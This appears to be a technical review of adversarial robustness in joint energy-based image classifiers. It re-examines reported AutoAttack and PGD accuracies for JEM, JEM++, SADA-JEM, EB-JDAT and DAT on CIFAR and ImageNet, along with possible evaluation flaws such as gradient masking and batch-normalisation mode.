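JEM's 4.28% is the easiest figure to accept, because the other published results also put JEM at about 10% or less. Croce and Hein's 6.36% came from an untargeted version of APGD-DLR, and on other networks the targeted version nearly always found more errors. The 8.20% described earlier came from only 512 images. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) lists 10.13%, but it describes using a separate ResNet50 to produce the attacked images for the models it compares. If those models include JEM, the 10.13% is its accuracy against attacks transferred from another network, which are usually easier to withstand.

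SADA-JEM is harder to interpret because it loses 14 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, while none of the nine AT networks loses more than 8.3. JEAT loses about 2, although its two figures come from different groups. SADA-JEM loses 32% of its PGD accuracy and JEM loses 41%, compared with at most 13% for the AT networks. PGD-20 evidently overstates the robustness of these two joint models more than that of adversarially trained ones.

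The JEM++ result is the most puzzling because its AutoAttack accuracy is almost ten times JEM's, but Yang and Ji had found the two similarly robust under PGD. A stronger attack can't explain this, since it could only have lowered the figure. If JEM++ had about 20% accuracy at 8/255 in 2021, roughly the same as JEM-0 on the 2019 curve, the same network can't have a true robust accuracy of 41% in 2026. Either the two tests used different networks or settings, or AutoAttack missed errors that plain PGD had found.

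The same conflict exists for SADA-JEM without AutoAttack. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* calls its robustness similar to JEM's under PGD, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured 43.64% for SADA-JEM and 7.28% for JEM with PGD-20. The 2022 curves may have shown JEM with refinement, which could explain the conflict. The 2019 attack had put JEM-10 at 47.6%, so SADA-JEM at 43.64% would have looked similar. In that case, the earlier papers' curves for the new models were right, and the JEM curve was wrong.

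Results for other joint models give no reason to expect 41%. HybViT also maximises log p(x) + log p(y|x), but uses a diffusion model instead of an energy-based one. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* reports that HybViT classifies 95.90% of clean images correctly but none under AutoAttack, so maximising this sum doesn't guarantee any robustness at 8/255.

It is also hard to tell which networks Jiang and colleagues attacked. The clean accuracy and FID they list for JEM and JEAT match those in the original papers. Their row for WEAT, the energy-weighted form of AT, repeats published averages for a much smaller ResNet-18. For SADA-JEM they list an FID of 17.38, but its developers had reported 11.4 at the same clean accuracy. The table therefore appears to mix new and published results, and the clean accuracy in a row may not come from the network they attacked with AutoAttack.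 They also mislabel at least one result, listing 66.12% for EB-JDAT, their own model, as a PGD result in one table and an AutoAttack result in another.

### Possible causes and how to test them

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different checkpoints or training runs | Attack the released networks and several retrained ones | Robust accuracy varies widely between copies |
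| Batch normalisation left in training mode | Fix its statistics and attack again | Robust accuracy drops |
| Shorter Langevin chains in training | Train one model with several chain lengths | Longer chains give lower robust accuracy |
| Masked gradients | More steps and restarts, larger perturbations, transferred attacks | Accuracy keeps dropping with effort, or stays high at very large perturbations |

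The most mundane explanation would be that the results came from different checkpoints. Nobody has published how much a joint model's robustness varies between training runs, but a swing from 4% to 41% would be extraordinary.

JEM++ and SADA-JEM use batch normalisation, which the original JEM left out. In training mode, batch normalisation makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, so an adversarial image that works in one batch may fail in the next. Evaluating the two newer models in this mode would make them look more robust than they are, without affecting JEM's figure. Batch normalisation might also change the network's real robustness, and training JEM++ with and without it could test this.

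The differences in chain length are at least consistent with the robustness results. JEM used 20 steps per update, and sometimes 40, while the clean accuracies of JEM++ and SADA-JEM match those of versions with ten steps or ten full passes. In the SADA-JEM experiments, longer chains reduced robustness significantly. But chain length can't easily explain why JEM++ is 11 points ahead of SADA-JEM if both used ten.

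Masked gradients would best explain SADA-JEM's 14-point drop. Croce and Hein's tests include two defended networks with clean accuracies of about 92.8%. APGD-CE reduced their accuracies to 59.09% and 69.62%, and the full AutoAttack reduced them to 29.35% and 26.93%. SADA-JEM's drop is smaller, but it also has high clean accuracy, and the cross-entropy attack also misses many of its errors. Because that attack misses so many, it is less safe to assume that AutoAttack's other three attacks find the rest.

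Transferred attacks would be a good way to test whether AutoAttack missed errors. Adversarial images made on JEM, or on a second copy of JEM++, could be run through the JEM++ network that scored 41.06%. Any image within the 8/255 limit that fools the network counts as an error, however it was made, so an accuracy below 41.06% on these images would prove that AutoAttack had missed some. A higher accuracy would prove little, because transferred attacks are often weak.

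Raising the perturbation limit tests whether the attack works. At 64/255 or 128/255, an attack can nearly erase an image's content, so if JEM++ still classified many images correctly, the attack would be failing.

A mistake with the pixel scale is also worth ruling out. Joint models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, where a change of 8/255 equals only 4/255 on the usual 0 to 1 scale. JEM-0 keeps 42.55% at 4/255, very close to JEM++'s 41.06%. This may be a coincidence. JEM's 4.28% shows no sign of such a mistake, and AutoAttack normally keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, which would noticeably damage images on the −1 to 1 scale. Printing the largest pixel change in the attacked images would settle the question in minutes.

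In their supplement, Jiang and colleagues report accuracy under each of the four attacks, as well as results with larger perturbations, more iterations, averaged gradients and transferred attacks, but only for the version of EB-JDAT built on JEM++. They report none of this for JEM++ or SADA-JEM themselves. SADA-JEM's accuracy under each attack would at least show whether APGD-DLR caused its drop.

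They also report a measurement that seems to support SADA-JEM's robustness. PGD changes the joint energy of an image by 2.66 on average for SADA-JEM, compared with 5.93 for JEM and 1.46 for an adversarially trained network, and the models with smaller changes are more accurate under PGD. They conclude that joint training narrows the energy gap between clean and attacked images, and that this explains JEM's robustness. But the attacked images come from the same kind of attack whose reliability is in doubt. If misleading gradients keep PGD from changing the prediction, they will also keep it from raising the energy, so a small gap can't rule out masked gradients.

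No independent group seems to have run AutoAttack on JEM++ or SADA-JEM. Xiulong Yang co-authored the 2026 comparison, which should have made it easier to obtain the right networks but also means the comparison isn't independent. Until someone attacks the released networks and publishes the checks, 41.06% and 29.63% are best read as upper limits, and the JEM++ figure may be far too high.

### The 2019 claim in 2026

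Jiang and colleagues still repeat the original claim, writing in their introduction that joint models show "surprising inherent robustness", although in their abstract they call this robustness far inferior to that of adversarial training. The introduction's description doesn't fit JEM, which misclassifies more than 95% of attacked images in their own table. It might fit JEM++ if that model's figure holds up.

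*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, November 2026) states that joint training "has been reported to improve" a classifier's adversarial robustness, citing the 2019 JEM paper and the SADA-JEM paper. Both papers do report this, and re-tests confirm a gain over standard classifiers. But the sentence does not give the size of the gain or mention the re-tests. The two cited papers contain PGD curves, and the JEM paper also claims that refinement makes JEM as robust as specialised defences.

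## 2025–2026: joint models built on adversarial training, EB-JDAT and DAT

Under AutoAttack (AA), joint models trained without attacked images are less robust than networks trained with adversarial training (AT). JEAT, trained on single-step attacks, kept only about 28% accuracy at 8/255. Two newer methods, both from 2026 conferences, use stronger attacks in training. Energy-based Joint Distribution Adversarial Training (EB-JDAT), by Jiang and colleagues, adds attacks to the training of an existing joint model. Dual Adversarial Training (DAT) starts from a classifier that AT has already made robust and trains it to generate images. The reported robust accuracies of both methods are at the level of good AT networks, so it matters how much of the robustness comes from the energy term and how much from AT alone.

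### The energy gap behind EB-JDAT

Jiang and colleagues based EB-JDAT on a comparison of each test image's joint energy E(x,y) before and after a PGD attack, using six CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Mean energy gap | Variance | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard classifier | 10.18 | 3.27 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.30 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 3.83 | 43.64% |
| PGD training | 1.46 | 0.83 | 55.08% |
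| TRADES | 1.01 | 0.45 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 0.31 | 66.12% |

The smaller the energy gap between clean and attacked images, the higher the accuracy under attack, without exception. Clean and generated images, however, had more similar energies in joint models than in adversarially trained networks. Jiang and colleagues concluded that a model could be accurate, robust and good at generating images if clean, attacked and generated images all had similar energies.

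Six models would fall into this order by chance only once in 720 times, so the correlation is probably real. But it doesn't show that a small gap makes a network robust. An attack that fails usually hasn't lowered the correct logit much, so a network that is robust for any other reason will also have a small gap.

The gap also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all the standard classifier's logits by ten would cut its mean gap from 10.18 to 1.02, level with TRADES, without changing any prediction on those images. A larger reduction in the gap also doesn't always come with a larger gain in accuracy. From PGD training to TRADES, the gap shrinks by 31% and accuracy rises by one point, while from TRADES to EB-JDAT, the gap shrinks by 12% and accuracy rises by ten points.

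A better test would train one network several times, changing only how strongly the training penalises the gap. EB-JDAT comes close to this with an ablation that switches off parts of the loss.

### How EB-JDAT trains

Write x′ for an attacked version of the photograph x. EB-JDAT models the clean image, the attacked image and the label together:

$$\log p(x,x',y)=\log p(x)+\log p(x'\mid x)+\log p(y\mid x',x)$$

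Each term on the right supplies one part of the gradient for the weight update, which goes as follows.

1. Run Langevin chains down the marginal energy, as in JEM++ or SADA-JEM, and call the result x̂. The likelihood term lowers E(x) and raises E(x̂).
2. Perturb the photograph by up to 8/255, then take five steps that raise its joint energy E(x,y) while keeping every pixel value within the limit. The result is x′.
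3. Reduce the energy difference between x′ and x. This is the term for p(x′|x).
4. Apply cross-entropy to the attacked image, as in ordinary AT.
5. Add the three gradients and adjust the weights.

Jiang and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps for the search. They chose five to get attacked images that were hard enough to be useful but didn't make training collapse.

A WideResNet takes one image at a time, so the energy of x′ given x is presumably just the marginal energy of x′, and x only sets where the search starts. The term for p(x′|x) is therefore not a true conditional density. In effect, it penalises energy differences near x. The search and the penalty are also mismatched, because the search raises the joint energy while the penalty appears to use the marginal energy. PGD on a standard classifier moves these two energies in opposite directions.

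Adding up the three losses with equal weights gives a surprising result, provided that all three use the same copy of the photograph:

$$L=\underbrace{E(x',y)-E(x')}_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\underbrace{E(x')-E(x)}_{\text{energy gap}}+\underbrace{E(x)-E(\hat x)}_{\text{likelihood}}=E(x',y)-E(\hat x)$$

This is exactly JEAT's loss. Jiang and colleagues attribute EB-JDAT's advantage over JEAT to modelling clean and attacked images together, but by this algebra the two methods minimise the same quantity. EB-JDAT's advantage would then have to come from its stronger training attack, the newer joint model it builds on or other training settings.

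However, the paper's formulas leave some doubt about the sign of the gap term. The likelihood gradient is written as the gradient of a loss to be minimised. If the gap term follows the same convention, it raises the energy of attacked images, the opposite of the stated aim. It would also lower the wrong logits on those images, which JEAT's loss doesn't do. The released code should show which version produced the results.

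### EB-JDAT's results

In January 2026, the abstract of the EB-JDAT paper gave the model's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 68.76%. That is its accuracy under PGD-20, and the results table lists 66.30% under AutoAttack. The conference abstract by Jiang and colleagues no longer gives a figure, but the introduction of the latest version still gives 68.76% as an AutoAttack result. The introduction also gives a lead of 10.78 points over the best adversarial training method, which is the difference between 66.30% and that method's 55.52%.

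| Model on CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SADA-JEM | 96.03% | 29.63% | 11.4 |
| EB-JDAT built on SADA-JEM | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |
| JEM++ | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.1 |
| EB-JDAT built on JEM++ | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |
| Most robust of nine AT networks | 87.74% | 55.52% | – |
| AT with 50 million generated images | 92.27% | 67.17% | – |

The three figures for EB-JDAT built on SADA-JEM may not all come from the same network. An earlier version of the paper lists the 66.30% with 89.79% clean accuracy. It gives the FID of 27.42 for a variant with an added perceptual loss, and that variant had 92.28% clean accuracy and 64.76% under AutoAttack. The supplement by Jiang and colleagues lists the same FID with 90.39% clean accuracy and the 68.76% under PGD.

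Even so, EB-JDAT is far more robust than earlier joint models in the same comparison, and it gives up less clean accuracy than most AT networks. But it does not beat AT in general. The last row of the table, also from the earlier version, shows an AT network with higher clean and robust accuracy. That network used 50 million generated images and 1,600 epochs of training, while EB-JDAT trained for 100 epochs on only the original photographs. The best networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, which are much larger, exceed 70% robust accuracy.

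In the paper's introduction, EB-JDAT reaches 35.63% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, 4.70 points ahead of the best AT method in the comparison. On a subset of ImageNet, it reaches 32.40% and leads by 7.88 points. The earlier version also lists a CIFAR-100 model without the perceptual loss, which is more robust (38.46%) but has a clean accuracy of only 68.35%. A standard classifier gets 80.73% of clean CIFAR-100 images right, so robustness there comes with a large drop in clean accuracy.

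### Adversarial training alone reaches 62.96%

For the ablation, Jiang and colleagues trained the JEM++ version with different weights on the three terms. The first row, which they call standard adversarial training, leaves out both energy terms.

| Likelihood weight | Gap weight | Cross-entropy weight | Clean | AutoAttack | FID | Collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 | epoch 41 |
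| 0 | 1 | 1 | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 | none |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 90.39% | 64.09% | 40.12 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 | none |

Without any energy term, this setup is 7.4 points ahead of the most robust of the nine AT baselines. The full method leads by 9.1 points, so about four fifths of its lead is present without the energy terms. Adding the gap term raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.7 points. Adding the likelihood term as well lowers it by 0.08 points, or eight images out of 10,000.

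Even the 1.7 points are uncertain, because the first run collapsed at epoch 41 while the other finished. The gap term may have helped simply by letting training continue. In the earlier version of the paper, a run with the likelihood term and cross-entropy but no gap term collapsed at epoch 20, with 43.56% accuracy under AutoAttack. The clearest benefit of the gap term in either set of runs is that it prevents collapse.

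Plain AT's strong result here is hard to explain. The nine baselines used networks at least as large and range from 50.23% to 55.52%. An accuracy of 62.96% would put this run level with AT networks that trained on a million or more generated images. Something in the shared recipe might be unusually effective, such as the augmentation, the optimiser or the way the five-step search picks its attacked images. The perceptual loss could also have helped if these runs included it, because such losses usually compare images through a second, pretrained network, which would bring in information from outside CIFAR-10.

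Alternatively, the test may overstate robustness for every model trained with this code. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training one of the nine baselines with the EB-JDAT recipe, then attacking both it and its published version with the same program. If the recipe is responsible, it deserves more attention than the energy terms, because anyone could use it for ordinary AT.

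### The checks for masked gradients

The supplement by Jiang and colleagues tests the JEM++ version for signs of gradient masking, and most of the results are reassuring. Accuracy falls steadily as the permitted perturbation grows:

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APGD-CE | 80.28% | 64.46% | 30.63% | 2.29% |
| PGD with averaged gradients (EOT) | 80.97% | 64.68% | 34.24% | 7.11% |

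More iterations also strengthen the attack, as expected. Accuracy under APGD-CE falls from 68.43% after one iteration to 64.97% after ten and 64.32% after fifty. The small change between ten and fifty suggests the attack has nearly converged. Averaging gradients over random runs makes little difference at 8/255, so ordinary randomness doesn't seem to be protecting the model.

Accuracy is 64.46% under AutoAttack's APGD-CE component, 65.29% under APGD-DLR and 70.72% under Square Attack, but 90.52% under FAB, about the same as the clean accuracy. FAB caused almost no additional errors on a network that the other attacks each cause to misclassify at least 20% of all images. This failure doesn't by itself raise the total AutoAttack accuracy, but it needs an explanation.

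Tiny variations in the network's output could have stopped FAB's adversarial images from fooling the classifier, as they did with JEM-0. One possible source is batch normalisation left in training mode, which might also explain the puzzling 41.06% for JEM++. The same problem could have inflated the 62.96% for plain AT, and averaging gradients over repeated runs on the same batch would not reveal it. This is a guess, but fixing the batch statistics and running AutoAttack again would test it.

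A smaller inconsistency is that the reported accuracy is 64.46% under APGD-CE alone but 64.61% under the full AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes APGD-CE, so accuracy under the full attack can't be higher on the same network and images. The difference is only 15 images, but the two figures must come from different networks, runs or settings.

In the supplement's transfer test, EB-JDAT correctly classified 37.72% to 39.19% of adversarial images generated against a PGD-trained network, depending on the attack. If the perturbations were within 8/255, the model's true robust accuracy is below 38%, not around 64%.

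That reading is probably wrong, because a TRADES network had only about 22% accuracy on the same images. TRADES keeps 53.40% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and nobody has found that AutoAttack overstates its robustness by 30 points. More likely, the transferred attacks used a larger perturbation limit, which the supplement doesn't state. At 16/255, for example, 39% accuracy would be compatible with the 30.63% that remains under APGD-CE. As published, the transfer test shows that EB-JDAT is more accurate than TRADES on these images, but it can't confirm the accuracy at 8/255.

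### How DAT replaces Langevin training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, do without Langevin sampling altogether. The generative half of DAT is the binary adversarial training that Yin, Li and Rohde introduced in 2022, with the marginal energy of a classifier's logits as the score for "real". One update on CIFAR-10 has these steps:

1. Attack a labelled photograph with ten PGD steps, within an L2 distance of 0.5, and compute the cross-entropy on the result.
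2. Take an image from 80 Million Tiny Images, choose a class at random and move the image up to T steps of length 0.1 in the direction that raises that class's logit. There is no limit on the total distance.
3. Compute a binary loss that rewards low marginal energy on an unattacked photograph and high marginal energy on the image from step 2.
4. Add the two losses with equal weight and adjust the network.

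With T = 40, the image in step 2 can move an L2 distance of up to 4, eight times the limit for the classification attack. Choosing a class first was important for stability, as training often diverged when the image updates followed the marginal energy instead.

The binary loss is

$$L_{\text{binary}}=-\log\sigma(-E(x))-\log\bigl(1-\sigma(-E(\hat x))\bigr)$$

where σ is the logistic function and x̂ is now the image from step 2. As in the 2022 method, this loss keeps training stable, but the model doesn't learn how common different images are.

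An earlier version of the paper, *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, derives what an ideal network would learn with unlimited capacity and data and a search that always finds the lowest energy. Every real image would have a marginal energy of zero, and each logit would equal the log of its class's probability. The image with logits (4, 1, 0), for instance, would instead have logits of about (−0.07, −3.07, −4.07).

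These logits give the same class probabilities as before. In the ideal case, then, the binary loss only sets a constant that is added to all logits and doesn't affect predictions. A real network has limited capacity and uses the same weights for both tasks, so the loss can still affect robustness, but the theory gives no reason to expect an improvement.

The theory does give a reason to expect adversarial training (AT) to help generative training. AT limits how fast the logits can change as the image changes, which keeps the energy gradients small. The 2022 method needed an explicit penalty to do this. When Yin and colleagues trained jointly on ImageNet, the gradients stayed bounded with AT but grew by orders of magnitude when ordinary cross-entropy replaced it.

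### DAT's two training stages

Batch normalisation helps adversarial training (AT) converge but makes the binary loss oscillate. DAT therefore trains in two stages. The first is ordinary AT with batch normalisation, which an existing robust classifier can replace. The second freezes the batch-normalisation statistics and trains on the AT and binary losses together.

On CIFAR-10, the first stage takes 300 epochs and the second about 26. On ImageNet, the second stage takes roughly one epoch or less. With T = 40, the whole procedure requires at most 1.41 times the computation of AT alone on CIFAR-10. None of the repeated runs diverged, a marked improvement on JEM.

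Because DAT trains in two stages, each DAT model can be compared with the robust classifier it started from. All robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack, but the perturbation limits differ between datasets.

| Network and attack limit | Clean | Robust | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5: AT | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| DAT, T = 40 | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| DAT, T = 50 | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
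| CIFAR-100, L2 0.5: AT | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
| DAT, T = 45 | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, L2 3.0: AT | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| DAT, T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4, L2 3.0: AT | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
| DAT, T = 30 | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L, L-infinity 4/255: AT | 78.25% | 59.40% | 44.46 |
| DAT, T = 110 | 76.58% | 57.94% | 4.11 |

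The second stage greatly improves the generated images and leaves robust accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. The ImageNet images are 256 × 256 pixels, far larger than earlier joint energy-based models could handle.

In the paper's main ImageNet table, the 23-point gain in L2 robustness for ConvNeXt-L, a modern image classifier, comes from changing the training attack. Accuracy under L2 attacks rises from 33.38% for the starting network to 56.40% for DAT. The starting network had trained against L-infinity attacks, but this DAT model switched to L2 attacks in its second stage. When DAT kept the L-infinity attacks, its accuracy under the L2 attack was 33.40%, practically the same as at the start. Switching to L2 attacks also lowered accuracy under the L-infinity attack to 51.90%.

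The CIFAR-10 results also make an earlier figure for SADA-JEM look too high. Jiang and colleagues reported 29.63% accuracy at 8/255, 25 points above JEM. Yin and colleagues list SADA-JEM at 31.93% and JEM at 40.5% under AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5. Another group had measured 26.37% for JEM under the same kind of attack, so the exact values are uncertain, but these figures give no sign that SADA-JEM is much more robust than JEM. JEM loses most of its L2 accuracy when the attack changes to 8/255, whereas SADA-JEM would lose only about two points. The comparison is imperfect because Jiang's and Yin's groups tested versions of SADA-JEM with different clean accuracies.

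### What robustness costs each method

EB-JDAT's 66.30% robust accuracy is for L-infinity attacks and DAT's 75.75% is for L2 attacks, so these figures don't show which method is more robust. The methods' compute requirements are easier to compare, though each has its own natural baseline.

EB-JDAT makes a joint model more robust but lowers its clean accuracy and image quality. Relative to SADA-JEM, it loses about 5.6 points of clean accuracy, and FID rises from 11.4 to 27.42. The version built on JEM++ loses 3.4 points, and its images get only slightly worse.

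In DAT, the classifier is already robust before it learns to generate, and learning to generate lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls by half a point at T = 40. The drop is larger on harder datasets, at 6.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.8 on ImageNet with the WRN-50-4, a wide version of ResNet-50. Running the search for longer improves the images but worsens the classifier. At T = 65, the WRN-50-4 reaches an FID of 4.94, but its clean accuracy drops to 58.78% and its robust accuracy to 40.74%. The researchers chose the second-stage checkpoint with the best FID, so a different choice might give a better classifier.

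DAT's class probabilities can also be less reliable than the AT network's. On CIFAR-100, DAT's confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 18.35 points, compared with 4.23 for the AT network. On CIFAR-10, DAT has the smaller difference, at 1.73 points compared with 3.39.

DAT's CIFAR-10 images are much better than EB-JDAT's, but its main version requires photographs from outside CIFAR-10, taken from Tiny Images. Yin and colleagues also trained a version whose searches start from random noise instead, as some of JEM's chains do. This version averaged 92.05% clean accuracy, 75.03% robust accuracy and an FID of 11.98 over three runs. The outside photographs therefore improve the images somewhat but have little effect on robustness.

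### What the energy term adds to adversarial training

Both papers include experiments that change the generative term but keep AT. These experiments come closer than any earlier results to isolating what joint training contributes to robustness.

| Change in training | Clean | Robust | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EB-JDAT: add the likelihood term | 89.84% → 90.37% | 64.69% → 64.61% | 42.57 → 39.67 |
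| DAT: add the binary loss, same augmentation | 92.34% → 92.68% | 75.73% → 75.93% | 33.04 → 15.35 |
| DAT: shift weight from classification to generation | 92.52% → 91.16% | 75.97% → 75.11% | 10.02 → 8.77 |

Adding the generative term changed robust accuracy by −0.08 points in one case and +0.20 in the other. Across five runs of the finished DAT model, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.07 points, so the 0.20 gain may be real, but it amounts to 20 test images. It may also come from the 26 extra epochs of AT in the second stage rather than from the binary loss. Neither paper reports a control that continues AT for the same time without the generative term.

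In the last row, the researchers swapped the weights on the two losses, from 1.4 for classification and 0.6 for generation to 0.6 and 1.4, and robust accuracy fell by 0.86 points. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that modelling the data makes the classifier more robust, because a stronger generative loss might then have helped, at least up to a point. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* describes this as a tension between the two tasks. Generation favours features that fit the original photographs, while robustness benefits from features that fit heavily augmented ones.

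AT also provides nearly all of the protection, and the energy term adds almost nothing, in the earlier test where the attacker tries to disguise unfamiliar images, SVHN house numbers, as familiar ones. JEM's AUROC in that test was only 7.3%, and Yin, Li and Rohde credited their binary method's much better result to training on outside images. But Yin and colleagues now report 83.1% for ordinary AT, which uses no outside images, and 83.3% for DAT.

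The energy term does improve the images, including those that show what would change a prediction. Photographs altered until DAT is about 89% confident in a different class have an FID of 25.53 against real images of that class. The FID for RATIO, another robust classifier, is 43.18 at the same confidence.

These experiments don't rule out that an energy term helps in other circumstances, because they all add it to a network that AT is already making robust, where there may be little left to gain. JEM's small advantage over a standard classifier shows that joint training can help when the network has no other defence. But neither EB-JDAT nor DAT provides evidence that modelling the data adds any benefit beyond that of AT.
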